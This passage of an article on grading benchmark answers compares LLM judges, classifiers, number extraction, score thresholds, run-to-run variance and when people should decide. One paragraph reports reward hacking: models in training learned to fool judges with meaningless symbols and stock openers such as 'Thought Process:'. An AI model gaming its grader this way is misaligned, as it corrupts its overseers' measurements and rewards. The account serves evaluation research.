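| LLM judge with the reference | Should reject | Should accept |
| Two-way implication | Should reject as a contradiction | May reject, because "people" doesn't imply "patients" |
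| Number extraction, exact comparison | Rejects | Accepts if it converts words to digits |
| Number extraction, 5% tolerance | Accepts, because the error is 4.2% | Accepts if it converts words to digits |

Wrong answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K usually differ from the reference in a number, so the results there provide some evidence that the classifier and the LLM judges can detect a wrong number. BERT-as-a-Judge matched 98.8% of the labels, and the two LLM judges matched 99.0% and 98.6%.

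For extraction, whether an output passes depends entirely on the tolerance. Much tighter limits can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more, as a relative tolerance of 0.0001 would.

### The threshold moves

If an LLM judge returns a score, someone still has to choose a cut-off. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) had two models answer 10,000 questions about short passages. When an answer didn't exactly match a reference, an LLM judge scored it from 0 to 1 for how well it preserved the reference's meaning. In a separate request, without the reference, the judge scored how well the passage supported the answer. The study shows how much the cut-off and the criterion affect the results, but it has no human labels, so it doesn't measure how well the judge agrees with people.

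| Checker | Claude Opus 4.6 accepted | Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 85.2% | 86.7% |
| Exact match, or judge's score for meaning at least 0.95 | 88.4% | 89.1% |
| Exact match, or judge's score for meaning at least 0.80 | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| Exact match, or judge's score for support at least 0.95 | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The two middle rows follow from the published distribution of scores. Lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80 puts Claude ahead of Gemini, because more than half of Claude's inexact answers scored in that range. The judge's instructions describe scores of 0.80 to 0.94 as partial equivalence with a meaningful omission or addition. Whether such answers should pass depends on the purpose of the benchmark.

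A judge that returns only yes or no still applies a threshold, but the author can't see it and can move it only by changing the prompt or the model. The exact cut-off matters less when a checker gives most outputs scores near 0 or 1. BERT-as-a-Judge's accuracy barely changed over a wide range of cut-offs.

A grader's verdicts can also change between runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised grading model changed 2.9% of its verdicts at least once across five runs on one set of answers. The model's average probability for each of these verdicts was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. An LLM judge in the same study repeated its judgement on 71 of 82 items.

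Judges that choose the better of two responses can vary even more. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed on an identical rerun, while the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge at that setting gave mixed verdicts on 10 of 50 comparisons over ten runs, although the overall winner never changed. Grading against a reference may be more stable, because the judge has a fixed answer to compare with.

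Switching to a different judge can change verdicts more often than rerunning the same one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time and with other judges 76%. Because judges share errors, adding more of them helps less than adding independent judges would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

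In training, a model can learn to exploit a judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi report that meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. In one training run, 94% of the outputs eventually became the phrase "Thought Process:". Another study they cite found that simple tricks fooled text-generating judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while classifiers that only return a score were robust. That result favours using a small classifier for training rewards, although a model trained against it for long enough might find other weaknesses.

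### Where a similarity score is still adequate

A similarity score works well when a mistake does little harm. Dev and colleagues used one to remove near-duplicates from a set of artificial examples, and tuned the cut-off by hand for each dataset, between 0.925 and 0.9999. A bad cut-off there loses a few usable examples or keeps some repetitive ones, but it doesn't affect anyone's grade.

Reviewers can also use similarity scores to sort outputs for review, since a low score often indicates an answer about something else. They should still check a random sample of high-scoring outputs, because some will have one wrong number. A simple program can move outputs with a changed number or an added "not" to the front of the queue.

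A crude first filter can be useful even if most of its warnings are false. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for wrong reference answers in cybersecurity benchmarks by flagging questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. An automatic verifier then found that the reference was wrong in 23.8% of the flagged cases and right in 65.4%.

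### When a person should decide

When equivalence depends on a purpose that the question doesn't state, a person should decide whether the answers match. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact calculation but may be equivalent in an applied one. They examined 80 cases in which their checker still disagreed with the benchmark labels, and attributed 53 to ambiguity or faulty labels. A better model can't resolve such cases until someone decides what counts as correct.

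Partial credit raises a similar problem. In *AuthTrace* (2026), an LLM judge and a human annotator agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong in 82% of cases, and most of their disagreements were about how much credit to give incomplete answers.

Human review is also worthwhile when the reference may be wrong, as the manual regrading of CORE-Bench showed. In SAGE-QA, the judge accepted more than 90% of the two models' answers to questions that the benchmark labels unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge is too lenient, and people would have to read the passages to find out.

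Finally, a person should check close cases when a single verdict has serious consequences, as in a safety review. One reader may not be enough. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attributed 19% of the disagreements between people and Nemotron to people misreading the text and 17% to Nemotron misreading it.
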